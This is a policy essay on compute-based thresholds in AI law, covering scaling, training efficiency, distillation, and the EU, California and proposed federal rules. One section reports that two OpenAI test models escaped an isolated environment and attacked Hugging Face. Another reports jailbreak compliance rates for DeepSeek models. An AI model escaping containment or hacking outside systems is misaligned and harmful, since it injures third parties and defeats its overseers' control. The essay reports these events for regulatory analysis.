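OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the loss of several of the company's models and the abilities they showed. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, at about 0.99 on OpenAI's scale, and GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step, at about 0.91. Below 0.8, the models began to show what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He emphasises that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

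These values can't be compared with the 1.80 and 1.85 above because OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of company code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*).

If even the developer can't predict what a larger training run will produce, a government has good reason to examine every unusually large run. But the same uncertainty means nobody can identify the number of operations at which a particular danger begins, so neither 10^25 nor 10^26 can be that number.

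OpenAI's figures also show that loss can miss a lot of progress. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss of OpenAI's models then improved sharply in 2026. A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens could explain part of the flat stretch, and the company admits that its test sample is small. Still, GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, so an official watching only pre-training would have badly underestimated the change.

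### How well compute predicts test scores

Regulators care about what models can do, so comparing compute with benchmark scores is a better test of the link between compute and capability. In "How predictable is language model benchmark performance?" (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used results from smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The mean error was 6 percentage points for the average score across a collection of difficult tasks and 18 points for individual tasks.

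An error of 18 points matters a great deal to a regulator worried about one specific ability. If the regulator predicts from compute that a model will solve 40% of a set of hacking problems, the true score could easily be 22% or 58%. Compute is therefore a better guide to a model's general ability than to whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Comparisons between developers are harder, because some get more out of each operation than others. A 2024 study of about 100 public models by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that model families followed a similar pattern but differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Researchers can allow for such differences with a regression of roughly this form:

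score = a + b × log C + (effect of release date) + (effect of developer) + error

In "Is there 'Secret Sauce' in Large Language Model Development?" (2026), Matthias Mertens and co-authors analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They attributed 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. Away from the frontier, better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. They also found that a single company could train two models, one more than 40 times as efficient as the other.

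These results support a threshold that only has to identify the largest and strongest models of a given year. They offer much less support for a fixed threshold meant to last several years, because the effect of release date keeps growing. A 40-fold difference in efficiency is also larger than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. If one model needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain ability, which is above both thresholds, a model 40 times as efficient would need 5 × 10^24, which is below both.

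### Why Heim and Koessler still choose compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because developers can easily estimate it before training a model, when they can't yet test the model or count its users. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check part of the estimate without learning the developer's methods.

Another argument for using training compute is that it is hard to game. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold will normally end up with a less capable, and so less concerning, model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold places regulatory duties on companies that can afford them.

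*Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, warns that the same incentive will lead developers to stop training at the threshold and release models that are more biased and error-prone than they would have been with further training. This could be true of everyday errors, but it is less of a concern for the catastrophic harms that California and New York regulate, since a model with too little training is also worse at planning a cyberattack. The incentive is probably weak anyway, because the duties cost little compared with a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

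The argument that compute thresholds are hard to game is less convincing when a developer can stay below the threshold without giving up capability. Heim and Koessler classify efficiency improvements as gradual progress rather than circumvention, which fairly describes the developer's motives. But the authority won't learn about the model through registration, whether the developer was avoiding the law or saving money.

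### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique, "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy", in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, access to tools and longer reasoning can all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Scaling laws predict loss much better than particular abilities, and the harm a model does depends heavily on how people use it. She concluded that thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and likely to fail.

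One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from September 2023. By her account, several much smaller models easily outperformed it within a year, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so by the 6PD formula:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 × 10^9 × 3.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

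Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model used about a fifth of the larger model's training compute, which is still a large improvement in eight months. But the comparison also shows that a model with few parameters can take a lot of compute to train, so parameter count would be a much worse basis for a threshold than compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper raises some relevant challenges but lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and misrepresents the regulations that use them. Hooker judges a threshold by whether it reduces risk, while they want it only to select models for closer examination. A threshold can miss a small model that beats last year's large one and still do this job, provided that neither is near the frontier. For example, Llama 3 8B was better than Falcon, but few people would have wanted either in a programme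 for the world's most dangerous models.

The two sides agree that efficiency gains make thresholds less reliable and that some small models are dangerous. They disagree about how fast thresholds lose reliability and how much error is acceptable in a filter. Heim and Koessler thought the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk might weaken gradually, which would leave governments time to adjust. Hooker expected it to change too quickly and unpredictably for that. Her objection would be much stronger if the best models of their day, not only improved small ones, began to fall below a legal threshold.

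### More capability from the same pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning typically used around 1% as much as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, so leaving it out seemed harmless. Reinforcement learning has since made this advice outdated.

DeepSeek's R1 shows why. Turning V3 into R1, mostly through reinforcement learning, raised total compute by roughly a fifth, by the estimates given earlier. DeepSeek reported that the score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 39% to 80%. By the usual scaling laws, using a fifth more compute for pre-training would have made a barely noticeable difference.

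The European and Californian counts include reinforcement learning, so they would include the extra fifth, but they don't measure how much the operations achieve, and these achieved far more than the ones before them. Kaplan makes a similar point about pre-training loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its explanation was that OpenAI could improve a smaller model more by expanding post-training than by doing another very large pre-training run. OpenAI has not published either total. If Epoch AI is right, a threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

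Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Once a company has used up the easy gains from post-training, it has to scale up the whole training run again, and compute and capability should rise together. GPT-5 would then be an exception during a change in training methods. This gives regulators little reassurance, because a threshold also has to work during such changes, when new abilities are most likely to surprise people.

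### Inference compute

A developer can also improve the answers of a finished model by letting it use more compute on each question. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it reported three results for the same AIME problems:

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 74% |
| Most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a separate scoring model | 93% |

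o1's training compute was the same in all three rows, so a law based on training compute would treat them identically, even though o1 could solve problems in the third row that it usually could not in the first. Pachocki acknowledges a similar gap in OpenAI's own preferred measure, perplexity (another way of expressing loss). Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports him saying that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

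Inference has a practical limit that training doesn't, because the user pays for it again with every question. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts at each step pays 1,000 times as much as one who needs a single attempt. This cost gives the public some protection against small criminal groups, but very little against governments or the developers themselves. A company with 100,000 chips can give its own unreleased model an enormous inference budget, so the most capable version of a model may be the one its developer runs internally.

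Training compute still limits what inference can achieve, since a weak model that never gets the right answer gains little from a thousand attempts. A threshold could include a safety margin for gains from inference, as Heim and Koessler suggest for post-training. The margin would have to grow whenever developers found a better way to use inference, and nobody can estimate it well in advance.

### Distillation

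Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the FLOP. DeepSeek's tests of R1 support this. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to write. The resulting model scored 73% on the AIME math exam. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same base model, the resulting model scored 47%.

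The fine-tuning was extremely cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model saw each one twice, the training took:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The base model took a lot of compute to train, however. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for this size comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. A threshold that includes the base model's compute therefore counts nearly all the compute used to train a distilled model. But it doesn't account for what the student gains from the teacher, which can include abilities that took far more compute to develop, because distillation adds little to the student's own total.

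According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, New York's RAISE Act, as signed by Governor Hochul in December 2025, also covered models made by distilling a covered model, regardless of how much compute they used. The final version follows California's wording more closely and appears to have dropped this clause. The clause would have been difficult to enforce against a company that copied a competitor's model without permission, because regulators could not have learned from its compute records or chips where its training examples came from.

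### From capability to danger

Heim and Koessler give two reasons for expecting more capable models to be more dangerous. First, many abilities have both good and bad uses. A model that can find software flaws for a company's security team can also find them for a thief. Second, people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage.

For the worst kinds of misuse, capability is necessary but not sufficient. A model that can't write working attack code can't carry out a serious cyberattack, however careless its developer is. If a model can write such code, its developer might still prevent harm by blocking dangerous requests, monitoring use and keeping the weights secure. If compute were likewise necessary but not sufficient for capability, a compute threshold would mostly err by covering too many models. It would miss dangerous models mainly when a developer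 reached a dangerous level of capability with unusually little compute.

Some risks don't fit this pattern, because they depend more on a model's defences than on its strength. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below California's threshold, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar American models. In the Center's tests, a common jailbreaking method made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A business that let such a model read its email and make payments could be in more danger than one that used a stronger, better-protected model.

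Koessler and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Both can change without further training. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it online, with filters and a record of each user's requests. A year later, it publishes the weights. Anyone can now remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved, so misuse is more likely even though the training compute hasn't changed.

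Before California adopted SB 53, its advisers similarly wanted the state to consider evaluations of risk and a model's effects on society as well as its size, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). The legislature kept the compute threshold but acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law (text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

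### Anthropic's models below 10^26

Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese wire report from early December (新浪网, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 2026).

If the statement is accurate, Hooker's objection now applies to some of the best models in the world. The Carnegie Endowment warned in October 2025 that better algorithms could produce more capable and riskier models below 10^26. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn recount that when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the threshold "an acceptable starting point" but cautioned that it might not cover some powerful models.

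The statement leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know, including the models' names, their compute totals, and what Anthropic counted. "Most" could include many small, inexpensive models. If a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, Anthropic could describe it as below 10^26 by counting only pre-training. Under SB 53, both count, so the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and it would be a frontier model.

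No outsider has publicly verified the claim. California has no compute figures of its own to check it against. The European Commission should have a compute estimate for any 2026 Claude model sold in the EU and trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it keeps such filings confidential.

In California, Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer, and would have to publish a safety framework, if it had trained even one model above the threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But the transparency report and the duty to report critical safety incidents apply to frontier models, so the law would require neither for a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic could publish the same information voluntarily, but it could also stop. An earlier version of the bill covered foundation models below the compute threshold, but legislators excluded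 them after opponents raised concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The statement is much weaker evidence against the EU's threshold. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations can still have used nine times the 10^25 that triggers the EU's presumption. To show that the EU's threshold no longer identifies frontier models, Anthropic would have to reveal that some of them used less than 10^25, which it has not claimed.

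If Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, they used under a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, an older model that they clearly surpass. That would weaken the idea that compute can rank models from different years. The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, due by January 1, 2027, must recommend whether to update the state's legal definition of a frontier model, so the state has an immediate reason to ask Anthropic for the figures.

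### The Hugging Face intrusion and SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released one of the models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California found the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

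The term "threshold" could be misleading here, because compute alone does not determine whether SB 53 requires a report. The model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and the event must be a "critical safety incident".

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the events that qualify. The table compares them with what happened at Hugging Face.

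| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model that results in death or injury | The models escaped, but with no known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | An autonomous cyberattack, but far below this scale |
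| A model deceives its developer to get around safety controls | Arguable |

The last row gives the best argument that OpenAI should have had to report, because the models did get past the controls around them. But the statute requires deceptive techniques directed at the developer, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The state's reading is defensible because a model can break out of a badly secured environment without deceiving anyone.

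The definition of an incident was therefore enough by itself to exclude the attack. The proposed remedies also suggest that officials saw the definition as the gap. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the list of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A longer list would not have brought the models under the law if they had been exempt only because of their compute.

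The state's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", followed on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, who proposed a national registry in 2023, among the report's advisers. The report recommends expanding incident reporting, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither account attributes the exclusion of the Hugging Face attack to the compute threshold or mentions a proposal to lower the threshold.

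OpenAI seems to have understood the problem the same way. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of "frontier models under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. That request would make little sense as a response to the attack if OpenAI believed its models were too small to be frontier models. But OpenAI has published no compute totals for them, so the request doesn't prove that they exceeded 10^26 operations. The compute threshold might have excluded one or both models, but only OpenAI and perhaps the state government can tell.

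The vetoed SB 1047 had the same 10^26 compute threshold as SB 53, plus a cost test, but it defined an incident more broadly. A model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, counted if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had died. Under that definition, California would have had a much better case for demanding a report within 72 hours, provided the models met the bill's compute and cost tests. Lowering SB 53's threshold to 10^25 without changing its definition would have made no difference.

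The attack also shows how much risk depends on things that compute doesn't measure. The same two models might have harmed nobody in a properly sealed environment with someone watching the alerts. In a lawsuit filed the same week as the state's report, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its tests. His claims, under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, don't depend on how much compute was used to train the models.

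## How should thresholds change as training becomes more efficient?

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Developers carry out larger training runs every year, so more models exceed the threshold, including many that are no longer among the most capable, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, because researchers find better ways to train, and developers can then reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold.

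### The arithmetic of efficiency

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year. A capability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t after t years, and it will take a tenth as much as today after:

t = log 10 / log g

If training becomes three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP about 2.1 years from now. The table repeats this calculation for other published rates. It also shows when the same capability would take 10^23 FLOP, which costs $100,000 to $210,000 in chip time by Clark's method.

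| Yearly gain in efficiency | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the developer would need about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the compute at which the European Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

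DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on these rates. Training it took less than a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, and it did better on most standard tests. This suggests that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The true rate was probably higher, since V3 did more than match GPT-4, but this is a single pair of models and one of the compute figures is an estimate.

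### Why the estimates differ so much

At the slowest rate in the table, efficiency doubles every 16 months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses this figure without giving a source. The figure matches the result of a 2020 OpenAI study of image-recognition models, which are a poor guide to language models.

The threefold rate comes from "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which better methods have the same effect as extra compute. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 5.3).

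In December 2025, Ho and another group of co-authors published "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", which measures capability by test scores instead of loss. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. The study gets around this by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, using a formula of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

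The parameter a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Once two models are on the same capability scale, researchers can compare their training compute even if the models never took the same test. The estimated efficiency gain was roughly sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty.

The figure of 60 comes from "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year", also from December 2025, by Aaron Scher of MIRI's governance team. Scher grouped models by capability and tracked the least compute that any new model in each group had needed. He offers the result tentatively.

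Much of the difference between 3 and 60 comes from what each study measures. Loss doesn't capture most of the improvement from post-training, so the 2024 figure is probably too low for today's models. Scher's method tracks the most compute-efficient models, which improve faster than typical ones. It also measures only how quickly other developers catch up to a capability level that someone has already reached, when they can use distillation to save compute.

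Scher's question is the right one for a regulator worried about the least compute needed to build a dangerous model, because a single model built that way could be enough to cause harm. But his rate can't be used to predict how fast the frontier will advance, since the leading developer has no better model to learn from.

A single rate may also mislead because some improvements help large runs far more than small ones. In "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), Hans Gundlach and co-authors retrained small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. These inventions explained only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain earlier work had estimated for that period. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, such as the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern continues, a laboratory training at 10^23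 FLOP will catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

### Wider access or a higher frontier

Efficiency gains let more developers afford a given capability, and they also let the richest developers build more capable models with the money they already spend. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in "Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" (2023). For example, if efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match today's $200 million run for about $22 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A company that spent $200 million again at that point would get a result that would take nine times as much compute today.

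Pilz and co-authors expect the biggest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, and smaller developers to reach them later. Governments can use the time in between to prepare. If a developer discovers a capability at 10^27 FLOP and efficiency triples every year, others will be able to reach it with 10^26 after about two years and with 10^25 after about four.

A government that mainly wants early warning of new capabilities can let its threshold rise with the largest training runs, because the leading developers will reach those capabilities first. If it is more worried about careless or malicious developers who reach them later, it has to keep the threshold where it is or lower it.

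Developers who reach a capability late matter more for some dangers than for others. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws. Help with making a biological weapon stays dangerous however good the newest models are, unless vaccines and detection have improved.

### How many models will exceed each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, bases its forecast on the total compute that the world will use for AI. Past data suggested that this total grows by a factor of 6.3 a year, and a separate analysis suggested 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, to get a rate of 4.1. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

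They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The size of the largest run was uncertain, so they varied its share of a year's training compute from 5% to 50% across 1,000 simulations. The table gives the median, with the 90% interval in brackets.

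| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years, though they call the result considerable evidence. The medians are probably somewhat low, since Epoch AI's dataset includes only notable models. On the other hand, the forecast counts models that developers might never offer in the EU.

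The forecast for 10^26 also assumes that developers keep using their growing supply of chips for larger training runs. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to expect fewer models above that threshold by the end of 2026 than the forecast's median of 24.

The forecast puts 23 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028, so the European threshold would need to rise about a hundredfold in four years to keep a regulator's workload level. By then, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would make each operation as effective as 81 were in 2024. A model just below the new threshold would therefore be equivalent to one trained with about 8,000 times the old threshold using 2024 methods. A regulator that raised the threshold only to limit its workload would exempt models far beyond any that existed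 when it began.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

A law could set its threshold as a fraction of the compute used to train the largest model so far, instead of as a fixed number. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the law covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

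The number of models within that range stays close to 15 a year, and a simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, and that runs ten times as large receive ten times as much compute in total. The number of models within a factor r of the largest is then:

N ≈ ln r / s

If the largest run takes 16% of the compute, near the middle of their range, and r is 10, the formula gives 2.3 / 0.16, or about 14 models in range. Total compute isn't in the formula, so its growth doesn't change the count. The count would fall to about five if the largest run took half of all training compute, and rise to 46 if it took 5%. A steady count therefore depends on the industry staying about as concentrated as it has been. The counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which are less smooth than the forecast but show no upward trend.

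A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady, which is convenient for an authority with a fixed staff and prevents the law from gradually covering ordinary models. But as the largest runs grow, it also exempts models with abilities that are still dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and the largest run is Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is then 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law covers a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that turns out to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. If the largest run then grows 4.5 times a year, in line with the past decade, the threshold will reach 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a newcomer will by then need only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to build a model with the same ability, which is less than a twentieth of the threshold.

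Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold would rise whether or not anyone had checked that society had adapted to the older capability. A defender of relative thresholds could say that society will have adapted by then, perhaps with the help of better models, and that may be true of many capabilities.

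Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run also creates practical problems. One company could exempt many of its rivals by carrying out a single enormous run. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret, and publishing the threshold would reveal it, since anyone could multiply by ten. Rounding the threshold to the nearest power of ten would hide the exact size but make the threshold change in large jumps. This design needs better records than a fixed threshold does, though a register of training runs would at least give officials the size of the largest run.

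A legislature could combine the two kinds of threshold, using a low fixed one to trigger registration and a relative one to trigger the expensive testing. Officials would then still know about the newcomer in the cyberattack example, even though it would have to do little more than file a form.

### Who can change the number

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect the state of the art. The Article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period. Kumar and Manning note that the threshold can be raised or lowered.

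As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have proposed a new threshold. It can keep the current one more easily than most regulators could, because it can also accept rebuttals from providers of harmless models above the threshold and designate dangerous models below it.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed it to address opponents' concerns and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Annual recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced the Attorney General's power.

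A law based on the January 2027 report would take effect on January 1, 2028 at the earliest, unless the Legislature treated it as urgent. If training efficiency tripled each year, a threshold that was right when the department proposed it would by then be three times too high. Reason Foundation, which otherwise likes the law's narrow scope, doubts that the department can persuade legislators to act each time. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices facing California.

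Requiring a vote to change the threshold guards against favouritism. The threshold determines who owes legal duties, so an official who could change it alone could bring a disfavoured company under the law or let a favoured one out. The EU's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since officials can change the threshold within months but elected bodies can block the change.

The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise its threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not lower it. The official could therefore adjust for the growing number of large runs, but not for more efficient training. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP proved dangerous, the official would have to wait for Congress to change the threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that later substantial modifications count toward a model's total, but this doesn't help if the total is still below 10^26 FLOP.

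| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Government, by decree | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after annual recommendations | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Up only |

An authority with good records could use them to set the threshold instead of choosing a rate from the research literature. It would take the least compute with which any registered model had passed a test for a dangerous ability, then divide by the efficiency gain expected before the next review. Suppose that model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the new threshold would apply for 18 months. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold should be 6 × 10^25 / 3^1.5, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold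 each year, it should be about 4 × 10^24. California couldn't do this calculation today because developers don't have to give the state their compute figures.

### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework* that would adopt the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company that develops a model above the threshold would be covered only if it also met one of two financial tests: yearly AI revenue over $500 million, or a yearly AI research and development budget over $1 billion. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Under the proposal, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

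Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, and the company told Reuters that the bill reflected the June framework (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The next day David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

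Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer separates frontier training runs from others. Clark's method puts the 2024 cost of a run that size at $10 million to $21 million, which many start-ups can raise. Sacks's prediction would be sound if compute were the only test.

The financial tests would make a large difference if the bill includes them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes them as part of the June framework and doesn't say whether the bill kept them. The table applies the framework's tests to three invented companies and compares the results with California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

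| Company | Anthropic's framework | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $30 million in yearly revenue, $60 million in yearly AI spending, largest model 1.5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Well-funded laboratory: $300 million in revenue, $700 million in AI spending, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Not covered | Basic duties | Duties of a large developer |
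| Established company: $2 billion in AI revenue, largest model 4 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up that Sacks wants to protect would have to spend more than 16 times as much on AI before the framework covered it. Baker Botts expects the bill to override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so the laboratory in the second row might lose its duties in California without gaining any federal ones.

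His warning is more convincing for large companies that aren't AI laboratories. As chips and methods improve, a run of 10^25 FLOP will become a routine expense, and the compute test will exclude hardly any company that meets the financial tests. The framework would then cover a software company with $600 million in AI revenue that trains a model for its own products, even if the model were years behind the best. The framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation, but not for the growth of the AI industry. An annual review could correct this if the agency had the power to change the criteria. But the lawyer Charlie Bullock considers the draft's rulemaking powers almost nonexistent and those in the FRONTIER Act very strong (thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

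If most cases depend on the financial tests, a legislature might question whether it needs the compute test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies based on characteristics such as their yearly spending on AI research or compute.

Sacks also objects to the kind of regulation Anthropic wants. In August he argued that it would leave many models waiting a long time for approval and hold the United States back in its competition with China. A columnist for Fortune (2026) replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. This example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

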